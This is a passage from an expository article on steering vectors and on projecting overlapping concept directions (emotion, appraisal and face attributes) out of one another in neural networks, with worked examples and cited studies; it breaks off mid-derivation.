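# Projecting correlated concept directions out of one another: what is isolated and what is lost

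## Concept directions and what projection does to them

Researchers often represent a concept in a neural network, such as anger or politeness, by a direction, which is a vector computed from the network's internal numbers. They use this vector to detect the concept or to change the network's output. Directions for related concepts tend to overlap. To find out what one concept does apart from another, researchers subtract the overlap from the first concept's direction, which is called projecting out the second direction. Whether the remaining vector represents the first concept alone depends on what the overlap consisted of.

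In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli then added each direction to the model's internal state while Moshi read out neutral sentences. With the angry direction added, an automatic emotion classifier rated the speech as more likely to be happy (average probability 0.334) than angry (0.184). The two directions overlapped heavily, so Kuli subtracted the component that all four emotions had most in common from each direction. The probability of "angry" then fell to 0.016. Subtracting only half of the common component worked much better, giving 0.288 for "angry" and 0.162 for "happy".

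The size of the push cannot explain the collapse, because Kuli rescaled every version of the vector to the same length. The subtraction also does not ruin vectors in general, since the sad direction, which contained little of the common component, worked about as well after the subtraction as before. The common component seems to have held some of what turned the angry voice happy and some of what made it sound angry. However, all of these scores come from a single classifier, and no human listened to the recordings.

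### Activations, directions and overlap

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position while processing an input. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with 16 layers, each activation has 2,048 numbers, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A concept direction is a vector in the same space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as pleasantness.

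The simplest way to get one is a difference in means: the average activation over examples that have the concept, minus the average over examples that lack it. For the angry direction, Kuli averaged over 800 recordings of angry speech and subtracted the average over neutral recordings. Another way is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads the concept from activations. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, trained one to predict how pleasant people had found an event they described. "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" has a pleasantness of 5 out of 5 in their data, and "A housemate came at me with a knife" has a 1. Their probe computes a score

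r = v · x + b

from the activation x, where b is a constant, and the weight vector v then serves as the pleasantness direction.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes:

x ← x + β v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and β sets the strength of the push. When Tak and colleagues added pleasantness at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the model more often named joy or pride as the emotion in a text. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, while a steering effect shows that pushing them along the direction changes the output. Neither shows that the network relies on that direction when it runs without intervention.

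The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones and -1 for opposite ones. The angry and happy directions in Moshi had a cosine of 0.69 at layer 24. Moshi's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the overlap is not due to chance. A network can still distinguish two concepts whose directions have a large cosine. At the same layer, a probe classified recordings as angry or happy with 75 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent.

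### The projection formula

Suppose a researcher has a direction v_A and wants to be rid of its overlap with v_B, the confounder. The part of v_A that lies along v_B is the removed component, and the rest is the residual direction z:

removed component = (v_A · v_B / v_B · v_B) v_B

z = v_A − removed component

In a two-dimensional example, v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Projecting v_B out of v_A removes 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves the residual (0.64, −0.48). The residual has length 0.8, and its dot product with v_B is zero. In general, a cosine of c leaves a residual with √(1 − c²) of the original length, which is about 95 percent at a cosine of 0.3 but only 44 percent at 0.9. Researchers commonly scale the residual back up before they steer with it, so a short residual does not necessarily mean a weak steering effect.

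The residual is v_A − 0.6 v_B, so its second coordinate is negative even though v_A's is zero. Steering with the residual promotes A and demotes B just enough to leave the activation's dot product with v_B unchanged. For example, the activation x = (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with v_B. Adding v_A raises the dot product to 2.6, while adding the residual leaves it at 2. Tak and colleagues describe choosing confounders as choosing which concepts to hold fixed.

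With several confounders, one puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and computes

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

z = (I − P)v

where I is the identity matrix. P projects any vector onto the span of the confounders, that is, onto the set of all their weighted sums. So Pv is the closest that a weighted sum of confounders can come to v, and z is what a least-squares regression of v on the confounders would leave unexplained. The matrix in the middle, (VᵀV)⁻¹, takes care of confounders that overlap with one another. Without it, the calculation would count the part they have in common more than once. The inverse exists only if no confounder is itself a weighted sum of the others; where that fails, a pseudoinverse does the same job. Tak and colleagues call z the "unique effect vector" of a concept.

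When two correlated directions are each projected out of the other, the residuals overlap as much as the originals did, but with the opposite sign. In the example, the residual of v_B after projecting out v_A is (0, 0.8), and the cosine between the two directions changes from 0.6 to −0.6 when both are replaced by their residuals. The formula guarantees only that each residual is orthogonal to the other concept's original direction. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, found this pattern in real models. They computed directions for three components of supportive replies: emotional reactions, interpretations of the other person's situation, and explorations (questions that invite the person to say more). In a Llama model, the cosine between explorations and interpretations was −0.45 before they projected the other two directions out of each, and +0.45 afterward.

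### Cleaning a direction and erasing from activations

Researchers use the phrase "projecting out" for two different operations. One cleans a direction: it replaces v with (I − P)v and leaves the network alone until somebody adds the cleaned vector. The other applies the same matrix to the activations themselves,

x ← (I − P)x

while the network runs, whatever the input. This is the simplest form of concept erasure. Erasing v_B from the activation (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6). The reading along B is now zero, and it would be zero for any other starting activation too. The reading along A has also changed, from 2 to 0.8.

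A probe gives the same reading under both operations. Reading the original v_A from an erased activation and reading the cleaned direction from an untouched one both give 0.8 here, and the results agree for any vectors because vᵀ(I − P)x is the same number whether one groups the matrix with v or with x. But erasure also removes the component Px from the activation that later layers receive, while cleaning leaves that activation unchanged.

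Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, distinguish editing the steering vector from editing the activations. Their "shared-direction removal" edits the vector before they add it, to test whether its effect depends on components it shares with the confounders. Their "shared-route removal" edits the activations at every layer and position, to test whether the effect depends on those components during the computation. The results can differ because a cleaned vector has no component along B at the layer where it is added, but later layers may still produce one in response, and only editing the activations would remove it.

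Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, carried out both operations on two small Qwen2.5 language models, using eight emotion directions and the task of labeling texts as positive or negative. They cleaned the directions by projecting out the main pattern of variation in emotionally neutral text. In the smaller model, steering by adding the uncleaned direction from negative to positive emotions moved the log-probability gap between the two labels by 0.101 on movie-review sentences, less than the strongest of 50 random directions (0.219). Adding the cleaned direction moved it by 0.799.

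Khan and colleagues erased the span of the uncleaned emotion directions from the activations to see what the model loses without them. Accuracy on tweets fell from 87.2 to 77.8 percent. Part of that loss reflects the size of the change. When they scaled the erasure down to match the size of a random subspace's removal, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the random removal did. On movie-review sentences, the corresponding difference was 0.7 points and not statistically significant.

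Erasure experiments also differ in what they measure afterward. Khan and colleagues looked at the model's own answers, while Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, removed a concept direction from each sentence's representation and measured a probe's accuracy. For movie reviews in one model, accuracy dropped by 93 percent, to about 0.06. Random guessing between the two classes would score about 0.5, so the probe gave the wrong answer far more often than chance, which it could not do if the sentiment had become unreadable.

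### Two readings of the removed component

The removed component can be read as contamination or as causal content that the concepts share. If it is contamination, the examples of concept A also happened to differ from the rest in some other way, such as length, topic or the presence of concept B, and the difference in means or the probe captured that difference too. Shou and Guan (2026) take this view in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, where they project the factors that give rise to jealousy out of one another to obtain "purer causal directions." If it is shared causal content, it corresponds to something in the network through which both A and B produce their effects. Anger and joy, for example, are both forms of high arousal, and a voice may need that arousal to sound like either.

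The formula gives the same residual in both cases. For example, two networks could have the same v_A and v_B as before and differ only in a vector g. In each network, some output score rises in proportion to the dot product of the activation with g.

| Vector added to the activation | Change in score, g = (0.8, −0.6) | Change in score, g = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| v_A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Removed component, (0.36, 0.48) | 0 | 0.6 |
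| Residual, (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Residual rescaled to length 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the first network, the removed component contributed nothing to the steering effect, and steering gets stronger without it. In the second, that component produced the whole effect. Nobody could distinguish the two networks using only v_A and v_B, because they differ in g, which the projection does not use.

Real cases fall at both ends and in between. Khan and colleagues' cleaned emotion direction resembles the first network, although they caution that their cleaning may also discard information relevant to sentiment. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a similar correction for neutral text on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It removed some noise from their readings but otherwise made little difference, as their qualitative findings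 also held with the raw vectors.

The empathy directions behave more like the second network. On Llama, the interpretation direction of Ha and colleagues kept 86 percent of its length after projection but only half of its steering effect, even though they restored its full length before steering. This result comes from one model and 200 test posts, so the exact fraction is uncertain. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that removing a single component tied to carrying out the task lowered steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points. *RASteer* (2026), a method for removing concepts from image generators, subtracts only part of the overlap with the concepts it should preserve, on the grounds that full removal can weaken the intended effect. It subtracts most of the overlap when the overlap is small and a smaller fraction when it is large.

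A weaker steering effect after projection does not prove that the projection cut into the concept, because contamination can also have steering effects. Kocielnik and colleagues built steering vectors from instructions to take risks in a card game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible." After they projected out directions for surface cues, the vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on the model's play. Kocielnik and colleagues took this loss as a sign that the vectors had mostly worked through a shortcut, a general push toward bigger quantities, whereas Ha and colleagues took a smaller loss, of half, as a sign of shared structure. The two studies chose different kinds of confounders. Ha and colleagues projected out two further components of empathy, while Kocielnik and colleagues projected out cues they had designed to capture wording and quantity. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge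 that such cues may express part of the intended policy, since taking more risk in this game largely consists of turning over more cards.

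## Finding out why two directions overlap

The cause of the overlap between two concept directions determines whether it is contamination or shared content. The concepts may occur together in the examples, as when most rude messages in a dataset are also angry, or the network may use a common component for both. Sometimes the meaning of one concept includes the other, as grief includes sadness. A network's activations also tend to share a large constant offset, which raises the cosine between almost any two vectors unless the researcher subtracts it. Better data or a better baseline can remove overlap caused by co-occurring labels or the offset, without projection.

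### Labels that occur together

Suppose a network represents concept A by a direction a and concept B by a direction b. Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal. The activation on any example is

x = aA + bB

where A is 1 if the example has concept A and 0 if it does not, and likewise for B. This network keeps the two concepts completely apart. In the researcher's data, however, 80 percent of the examples with A also have B, against 20 percent of those without A. With 100 examples, half of which have A, the counts are:

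| | B = 1 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 40 | 10 |
| A = 0 | 10 | 40 |

The mean activation is a + 0.8b over the examples with A and 0.2b over the rest, so the difference in means is v_A = a + 0.6b. The same calculation for B gives v_B = b + 0.6a. The cosine between the two vectors is 1.2/1.36, or 0.88.

Projecting v_B out of v_A leaves 0.47(a − 0.6b). This residual has a cosine of 0.86 with the true direction a, the same as v_A. Only the sign of the contamination has changed, because v_B is contaminated too. Steering with v_A adds 0.6 units of B for every unit of A, while steering with the residual subtracts 0.6 units. If the researcher had known b and projected it out instead, the result would have been exactly a.

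Projection reverses the contamination exactly only when both concepts move the activation equally far. If B's effect is three times as large, so that x = aA + 3bB, then v_A is a + 1.8b and has a cosine of only 0.49 with a. Projecting B's direction out of v_A leaves a multiple of a − 0.2b, whose cosine with a is 0.98. But projecting v_A out of B's direction does as much damage, lowering its cosine with b from 0.98 to 0.49. Projecting a strong concept out of a weak one can therefore remove most of the contamination, while projecting the weak one out of the strong one can add more than was there before.

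Even a modest correlation between labels produces a large cosine between their directions. The table below is again for the case where each label applies to half of the examples and the two effects are equal in size.

| Correlation between the labels | Cosine of v_A and v_B if a and b are orthogonal | Cosine of v_A and v_B if a and b have a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
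| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

A measured cosine of about 0.6 could come from a network that separates the concepts perfectly or from one that represents them with heavily overlapping directions.

Probes have the same weakness. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested them on simulated images, where they knew which concepts influenced each network. As they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold. They also examined a skin-cancer classifier whose training images did not contain a certain microscope artifact. The artifact's probe score rose as it appeared more often on melanomas in the test images, reaching 12 percent of the total across all concepts. The classifier did not change, so the rise came entirely from the test images.

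### Balancing the data or regressing on both labels

The simplest fix is to keep ten examples from each of the four cells, which discards 60 of the 100 examples. B is then equally common with and without A, so its contribution cancels and the difference in means is a.

Researchers who produce their own examples can balance them from the start. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, built 100 pairs of inputs per concept that differ only in the attribute of interest, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad." For images, they had an editing model change one attribute and preserve the rest. But balancing only helps with properties the researchers thought to control. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that differences in topic, style or length can remain even in a dataset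 balanced on known confounds.

The other repair keeps all the examples and fits both labels at once:

x = c + β_A A + β_B B + error

Here c is a constant vector. In a model with 2,048 numbers per activation, this is 2,048 ordinary regressions with the same two predictors. The coefficients on A form the vector β_A, and those on B form β_B. In the worked example, these equal a and b. If the regression includes only one of the labels, its coefficients are the difference in means for that label.

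The regression depends on examples where the labels disagree. If A and B always occur together, no method can separate their effects using these data, and if they almost always do, the estimates will be noisy. The regression also assumes that the two effects add up, so a response that appears only when both concepts are present needs an interaction term.

Adding many labels also requires more data. Partial R² measures what a concept explains after accounting for all the others. In simulations by Rane and colleagues, it did not inflate as the correlations rose, but with 30 concepts and 500 examples, it gave irrelevant concepts several times as much importance as their proposed method did. Their method kept the inflation to a factor of 1.0 to 1.2, but it relies on a rule that assigns shared variance to whichever concept contributes most strongly.

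### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem shows how the regression separates the two labels. Regressing A on B, keeping the residual Ã, and then regressing the activations on Ã alone gives the same coefficient on A as the full regression. Frisch and Waugh published the theorem in 1933 and Lovell developed it further in 1963, although *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result in statistics back to 1907.

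In the example, the best linear prediction of A is 0.2 + 0.6B. Subtracting it from A gives these residuals:

| Examples | Number | Ã | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 0.2 | a + b |
| A only | 10 | 0.8 | a |
| B only | 10 | −0.8 | b |
| Neither | 40 | −0.2 | 0 |

Multiplying each activation by its Ã and summing gives 8(a + b) + 8a − 8b = 16a. The squares of Ã sum to 16, so dividing the first sum by the second gives a. The ten examples with only A carry the same total weight as the 40 with both, so the regression balances the cells by weighting them instead of discarding data.

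*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that residualizing the predictor is crucial but doing the same to the outcome is optional. Removing B's contribution from the activations but leaving the label A unchanged would give 0.64a here, which has the right direction but is too short.

Statistical control and projecting one concept direction out of another both use the matrix I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but with different columns in V. In statistical control, each column is a list of labels with one entry per example, so 100 examples give a 100 by 100 matrix. In vector projection, each column is a direction with one entry per activation coordinate, so the matrix for Llama 3.2 1B is 2,048 by 2,048. Control makes the label Ã uncorrelated with B across the examples, while projection makes the residual direction orthogonal to v_B across the coordinates. That orthogonality doesn't measure how often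 the concepts occurred together.

The two procedures give different answers even on simple data. In the worked example, control returns a and projection returns a multiple of a − 0.6b. If the labels were uncorrelated but the network's own directions had a cosine of 0.5, control would return the overlapping directions unchanged, and projection would remove the overlap. So it is misleading to describe a residual direction as the effect of A "controlling for" B, as if it were a regression coefficient.

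Residualizing one variable can also change what the coefficients of the others mean. *Unraveling Residualization* (García García, Salmerón Gómez and García García, 2024) fits US bond yields with a short-term and a medium-term component whose correlation is −0.99. Replacing the medium-term component with its residual left its coefficient for January 1985 at 30.9 but changed the short-term coefficient from 14.4 to −6.5. The fit was equally good, but the short-term coefficient now included the effect of everything the two components had in common. The paper recommends residualizing only if the residual has a sensible interpretation, which is good advice for concept directions too.

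### Concept vectors for celebrity faces

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, compared the correlations between labels with the cosines between concept vectors in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, to recognize blond hair. They then computed one vector per attribute from the last convolutional layer of each classifier by regressing the activations on that attribute's label alone. For a yes-or-no label, this vector has the same direction as a difference in means, so it can be contaminated in the same way as in the worked example.

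The tables of cosines and label correlations had very similar patterns. Both contained one block of attributes associated with women, such as lipstick and earrings, and another associated with men, such as mustaches and neckties. Smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth often occurred together and had similar vectors. This match could mean that co-occurring labels contaminated the vectors, but it would also appear if the networks had learned common components from the same photographs, in which the attributes were correlated. Recomputing the vectors on balanced photographs would help distinguish these explanations.

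Erogullari and colleagues instead retrained all the vectors together with an orthogonality penalty:

loss = error in fitting the labels + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ is the table of their cosines, and the penalty grows as the vectors overlap. Values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ were tried on VGG16. To check whether each vector still detected its attribute, its AUROC was measured, the probability that a photograph with the attribute scores higher along the vector than one without it.

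With a small penalty, the average AUROC rose slightly. A penalty weight α between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave the best combination of essentially orthogonal vectors and high AUROC. Stronger penalties made detection drastically worse, because the vectors were already orthogonal and the penalty began to outweigh the fit to the labels. Erogullari and colleagues expect an extreme penalty to produce random orthogonal directions that no longer represent the concepts.

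The averages hide large differences between attributes. In a separate run with a moderate penalty, "Pale Skin" gained the most and "Young" lost the most, while "Black Hair" hardly changed. A plausible explanation for the loss in "Young" is that making it orthogonal to gray hair, baldness and a receding hairline, which are also among the 40 attributes, removed much of the evidence of age.

Unlike projecting one vector out of another, retraining all the vectors together does not require any of them to be clean at the start. In the worked example, the orthogonal unit vectors closest to a + 0.6b and b + 0.6a are a and b themselves. The method succeeds there because the network's own directions are orthogonal. If those directions overlapped, the penalty would still force the retrained vectors apart.

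The retrained vectors behaved better in two tests. In an image generator, adding the original necktie vector also produced mustaches and eyeglasses, while the retrained vector added a necktie without them. That comparison rests on a few sample images, but the second test was quantitative. Erogullari and colleagues stamped a date on 40 percent of the blond photographs and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a classifier would learn to rely on the stamp. They also placed a white box in half of the stamped photographs and 10 percent of the unstamped ones. Removing the stamp's original vector from the activations substantially lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. When they removed the retrained vector instead, the classifier did well on both unaltered photographs and photographs that all had the stamp. The researchers had good reason to treat the overlap as contamination here, because they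 had created the correlation between stamp and box themselves.

### When one meaning includes the other

The CelebA labels include both "Goatee" and "No Beard." A goatee is a kind of beard, so these labels conflict by definition, and no selection of photographs could make them independent. A penalty that drives the cosine between their vectors to zero removes part of what the concepts mean.

In the notation of the worked example, let A be having a goatee and B be having any beard. Every goatee is a beard, so no example has A without B, and the researcher cannot balance the data across the four combinations of labels. The regression on both labels still works, but it finds a by comparing goatees with other beards, so a represents what distinguishes a goatee from other beards. The full difference between a goatee and a clean-shaven face is a + b, so adding a alone to a clean-shaven face would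 leave out what goatees share with other beards.

Similarly, removing the sadness direction from the grief direction may leave a residual that captures well how grief differs from other sadness, but this residual is unlikely to produce grief on its own.

### Overlap that the network has learned

Correlations in the training data can also lead a network to place concepts in overlapping directions. Rebalancing the examples used to extract the directions would not undo this. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. Words that occur together got overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas."

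The directions overlapped less when the network had more dimensions. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, clusters of related words were clearly visible, and with 800 they were weaker. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, restored the clusters. In a smaller experiment with 12 features, the directions became orthogonal as the number of dimensions approached 12. Projecting out the overlap would discard part of the signal that the compressed network used for reconstruction.

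These arrangements depend closely on the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between class directions across separately trained networks. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between the networks' patterns of cosines was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when input correlations extended across all the classes. Finding the same overlap in several networks is therefore weak evidence that the concepts share a mechanism, because similar training data could also produce it.

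Correlated concepts can have nearly orthogonal directions, so a correlation between labels is no reason to assume that the network mixes the concepts. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trained simulated models on concepts with random dependencies among them. Given enough dimensions, the models tended to learn nearly orthogonal directions even for dependent concepts. In Meta's LLaMA-2, the directions for different concepts in the output vocabulary were also nearly orthogonal.

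### The common offset and the choice of baseline

Activations do not cluster around zero. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average activation for each vocabulary item in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At the last layer, the typical distance of these averages from their common center was only about 0.3 times the center's distance from zero. Two vectors at that typical distance from the center would have a cosine of about 0.92 even if their offsets from it were orthogonal.

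*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) proposed subtracting the overall mean for this reason. For single-word concepts, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) similarly subtracted the average activation over 100 assorted words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge."

A difference in means doesn't need to be corrected for a shared offset, because an offset that is the same in both groups cancels. Offsets that differ by type of input also cancel if each difference is computed within one type. In the multimodal models of Zeng and colleagues, text and images occupied clearly separate regions, but the text and image vectors for the same concept often pointed in similar directions.

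Two concept directions can also overlap because both were computed by subtracting the same neutral average. Suppose the average activations for happy, sad and neutral text are equally far from the overall mean, in three orthogonal directions. Subtracting the neutral average from the other two gives vectors with a cosine of 0.5, because both contain the neutral direction with a minus sign. One remedy, used in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, is to subtract the mean of all the class means instead.

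After subtracting a neutral average, Jeong (2026), *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found no negative cosines between opposite emotions in any of the models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, happy and sad had a cosine of 0.32. Jeong suggests that the general crowding of activations in one direction hides the opposition. But the subtraction would already have canceled a constant offset, so some of the overlap may come from the shared baseline, the neutral average subtracted from both vectors.

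In Moshi, the speech model from the opening experiment, the neutral baseline is probably not the main cause of the overlap. The baseline should affect all four emotions, but the component they had most in common was closely aligned with angry, happy and surprised (cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 at layer 24) and only weakly with sad (0.245 in absolute value).

### A sequence of checks

A researcher who finds a large cosine between two directions can begin by tabulating the correlations between all the labels in the extraction data, including properties such as length, topic, source and speaker where available. If two labels have a correlation of 0.3, the extracted directions could have a cosine of about 0.55 even if the underlying directions are orthogonal. Projecting one extracted direction out of the other at this stage risks merely reversing the contamination.

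The next step is to balance the examples, or to regress on all the labels at once, and then recompute the cosines. If the overlap disappears, the new directions are the ones the researcher wanted and need no projection. If it remains, using a different baseline will show whether the neutral examples caused it. If one concept includes the other, the researcher has to decide whether to study the whole concept or only what distinguishes it from the other.

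Smaller samples make directions noisier, and independent noise pulls cosines toward zero, so noise alone can cause a drop after rebalancing. The cosine between two estimates of the same concept, made from separate halves of the data, helps show how large this effect is. Kuli made this comparison for Moshi by dividing the ten speakers into two groups. The cosines between different emotions fell by about a third when the directions came from different speakers, and Kuli attributes that part of the overlap to speaker identity. But across the two groups, the angry direction had a cosine of only 0.65 with itself, and its cosine with surprise was nearly as high, at 0.60. The fall may therefore reflect how much directions vary between groups of speakers, and most of the overlap between angry and surprised speech may remain.

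Comparing layers also helps explain an overlap, because the examples and labels stay the same while the network's representation changes. In SmolLM2, the average cosine between 20 emotion vectors was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the network, 0.36 halfway, 0.41 at three quarters and 0.93 at the end. Jeong attributes the high early value to features of the individual words and the high final value to next-word prediction. Label correlations alone could not produce changes this large, although they can matter more at layers where one concept has a much stronger effect than the other. An overlap that is large in the early layers and small in the middle probably comes more from similar inputs than from a shared concept. An overlap that persists in the middle layers, after rebalancing and with a different baseline, is a better candidate for a component that the network uses for both concepts.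 A steering experiment can then test whether it does.

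## Choosing which concepts to project out

Two concept directions may still overlap after a researcher has balanced the examples and changed the baseline. The researcher then has to choose the confounder set, which is the set of directions to project out of the target direction. This choice determines what the residual direction means. Projecting message length out of an anger direction leaves a cleaner direction for anger, while projecting out unpleasantness leaves a direction for something other than anger. Both concepts could have the same cosine with the anger direction, so the researcher has to consider how each concept relates to anger and to the output under study.

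### Causal roles of the second concept

Suppose a researcher studies how anger in a user's message affects the harshness of a model's reply. A second concept B could have any of these relations to anger:

| Role of B | Example of B | What projecting out B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance in the data | Message length | Anger without an accident of sampling |
| Common cause of anger and harshness | An insult earlier in the conversation | Anger without the insult's own effect on the reply |
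| Mediator through which anger acts | Readiness to retaliate | The effect of anger that bypasses retaliation |
| Component of the meaning | Unpleasantness | What sets anger apart from other unpleasant states |
| Consequence that does not affect the reply | Expecting the user to leave | Anger with this consequence held back |
| Near-synonym | Fury | Small differences in usage, and noise |
| Placebo | Day of the week | Practically the original direction |

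Mediators are easy to mistake for nuisances. Suppose the network represents anger along a and readiness to retaliate along b, two orthogonal directions of length 1. Each unit of anger produces 0.7 units of retaliation, so the anger direction computed from examples is v_A = a + 0.7b. Harshness rises by 0.3 for every unit along a and by 1 for every unit along b. Steering with v_A therefore raises harshness by

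0.3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.0

Projecting out b leaves a, which raises harshness by 0.3. This is anger's direct effect, the part that does not run through retaliation, but it understates the total effect, which is still 1.0. If the researcher scales the residual back up to the length of v_A, harshness rises by 0.37, which is neither the direct nor the total effect.

Suppose instead that anger does not produce retaliation in this network, but the angry examples happened to come from people who also wanted to retaliate. The anger direction is again a + 0.7b, and steering with it raises harshness by 1.0. But the total effect of anger is now 0.3, so projecting out b gives the correct answer.

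An experiment on the inputs can distinguish whether retaliation is a mediator or a nuisance. The researcher rewrites messages to be angrier and changes nothing else. The reading along b will rise if anger produces retaliation and stay the same if retaliation is a nuisance. Steering along b alone then shows whether retaliation affects the reply, as a mediator must.

The choice of layer also matters, because projection estimates the direct effect only if the mediator is already present at the layer where the researcher steers. A network may compute retaliation only several layers after it computes anger. At the earlier layer, v_A then has no component along b, so projecting out b changes nothing. Steering with the residual still triggers retaliation in later layers and has the full effect of 1.0.

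An insult that causes both anger and a harsh reply is a confounder, so projecting out its direction makes sense. But researchers often have only a direction for something else the insult causes, such as embarrassment. Projecting that out removes only part of the insult's contribution and also subtracts embarrassment itself.

Controlling for a consequence of the target concept does more damage in a regression on labels than in vector projection. Suppose anger and being in a hurry both make people write short messages. Among short messages, those that are not angry will come from people in a hurry more often than the angry ones do. A regression of the activations on anger and shortness would therefore give an anger direction that points away from hurry, even if anger and hurry were unrelated in the data.

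No experiment on the network can settle whether unpleasantness is a component of anger, because that depends on how anger is defined. Near-synonyms pose a more practical problem. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.987, so projecting one out of the other would leave a vector with 16 percent of the original length. Scaling this residual back to full length would magnify any estimation error in it about sixfold.

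Projecting out an unrelated concept, such as the day of the week, should have almost no effect on the target direction. Shou and Guan included a placebo of this kind in their study of jealousy. In Gemma's 4,608 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.015 with the target, so projecting it out removes about 0.02 percent of the target's squared length. If projecting out the placebo removes much more, the extraction method has probably added a shared component to both directions.

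### Appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B

Tak and colleagues projected out a family of related concepts at once. They started from appraisal theory, a psychological theory in which emotions arise from how people evaluate a situation. These evaluations are called appraisals, and they include how pleasant an event was and whether somebody else caused it. The theory predicts that an unpleasant event feels more like guilt if people hold themselves responsible and more like anger if they blame someone else.

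Tak and colleagues used 6,800 short descriptions of events. Each writer described an event that had made them feel one of 12 emotions, or no particular emotion, and rated it on 23 appraisals from 1 to 5. Each model read the descriptions and named the emotion, and the researchers kept only the descriptions for which it chose the writer's label. This left at least 2,700 per model. They then trained a separate probe for each appraisal at each layer.

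To isolate an appraisal, they projected all the other appraisal directions out of its direction in one step and steered with the resulting "unique effect vector." Because the directions are probe weights, this steering changes the target probe's prediction without changing any other probe's prediction at that layer.

At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the model's answers shifted as the theory predicts. Promoting pleasantness increased joy and pride, and demoting it increased sadness, guilt and anger. Promoting other-agency, the sense that somebody else caused the event, increased anger, and demoting it increased guilt. In early layers, however, strongly promoting pleasantness could reduce joy and pride, and in late layers the steering had little effect.

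Tak and colleagues also steered with two appraisals together, adding or subtracting their directions and then projecting out only the appraisals they wanted to hold fixed. Promoting pleasantness while demoting other-agency produced pride and eliminated joy, whereas promoting both produced more joy. Other-agency had been in the confounder set when they steered with pleasantness alone, and moving it out changed which positive emotion the model produced.

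Tak and colleagues do not report steering with the unprojected appraisal directions. They did steer with unprojected emotion directions, which worked much better after layer 9 than before it, but those directions target the answer itself. The experiment therefore shows that the residuals can shift the answers in sensible ways, but not that projection improved the steering. The raw pleasantness direction might have produced joy and pride just as well.

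They also caution that appraisals may only correlate with emotions, or that emotions may cause appraisals rather than the reverse. Steering alone cannot rule out, for example, that the network first recognizes anger and then infers that somebody else was to blame, which would make other-agency a consequence of anger.

The makeup of the confounder set is also uncertain. Tak and colleagues analyzed a subset of the appraisals, chosen for their known association with emotions, and do not state how many they projected out. The full list contains both "pleasantness" and "unpleasantness." Projection removes everything along a direction regardless of sign, so projecting out an opposite removes as much as projecting out a synonym. If both ratings were in the set, the pleasantness residual would mostly reflect how the two ratings differ from exact opposites.

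### How the loss grows with the number of related concepts

Related concepts may overlap because they all contain one common factor, such as arousal in the case of several emotions. Each additional concept in the confounder set then removes more of this factor from the target. Suppose every direction is

v_i = √½ g + √½ u_i

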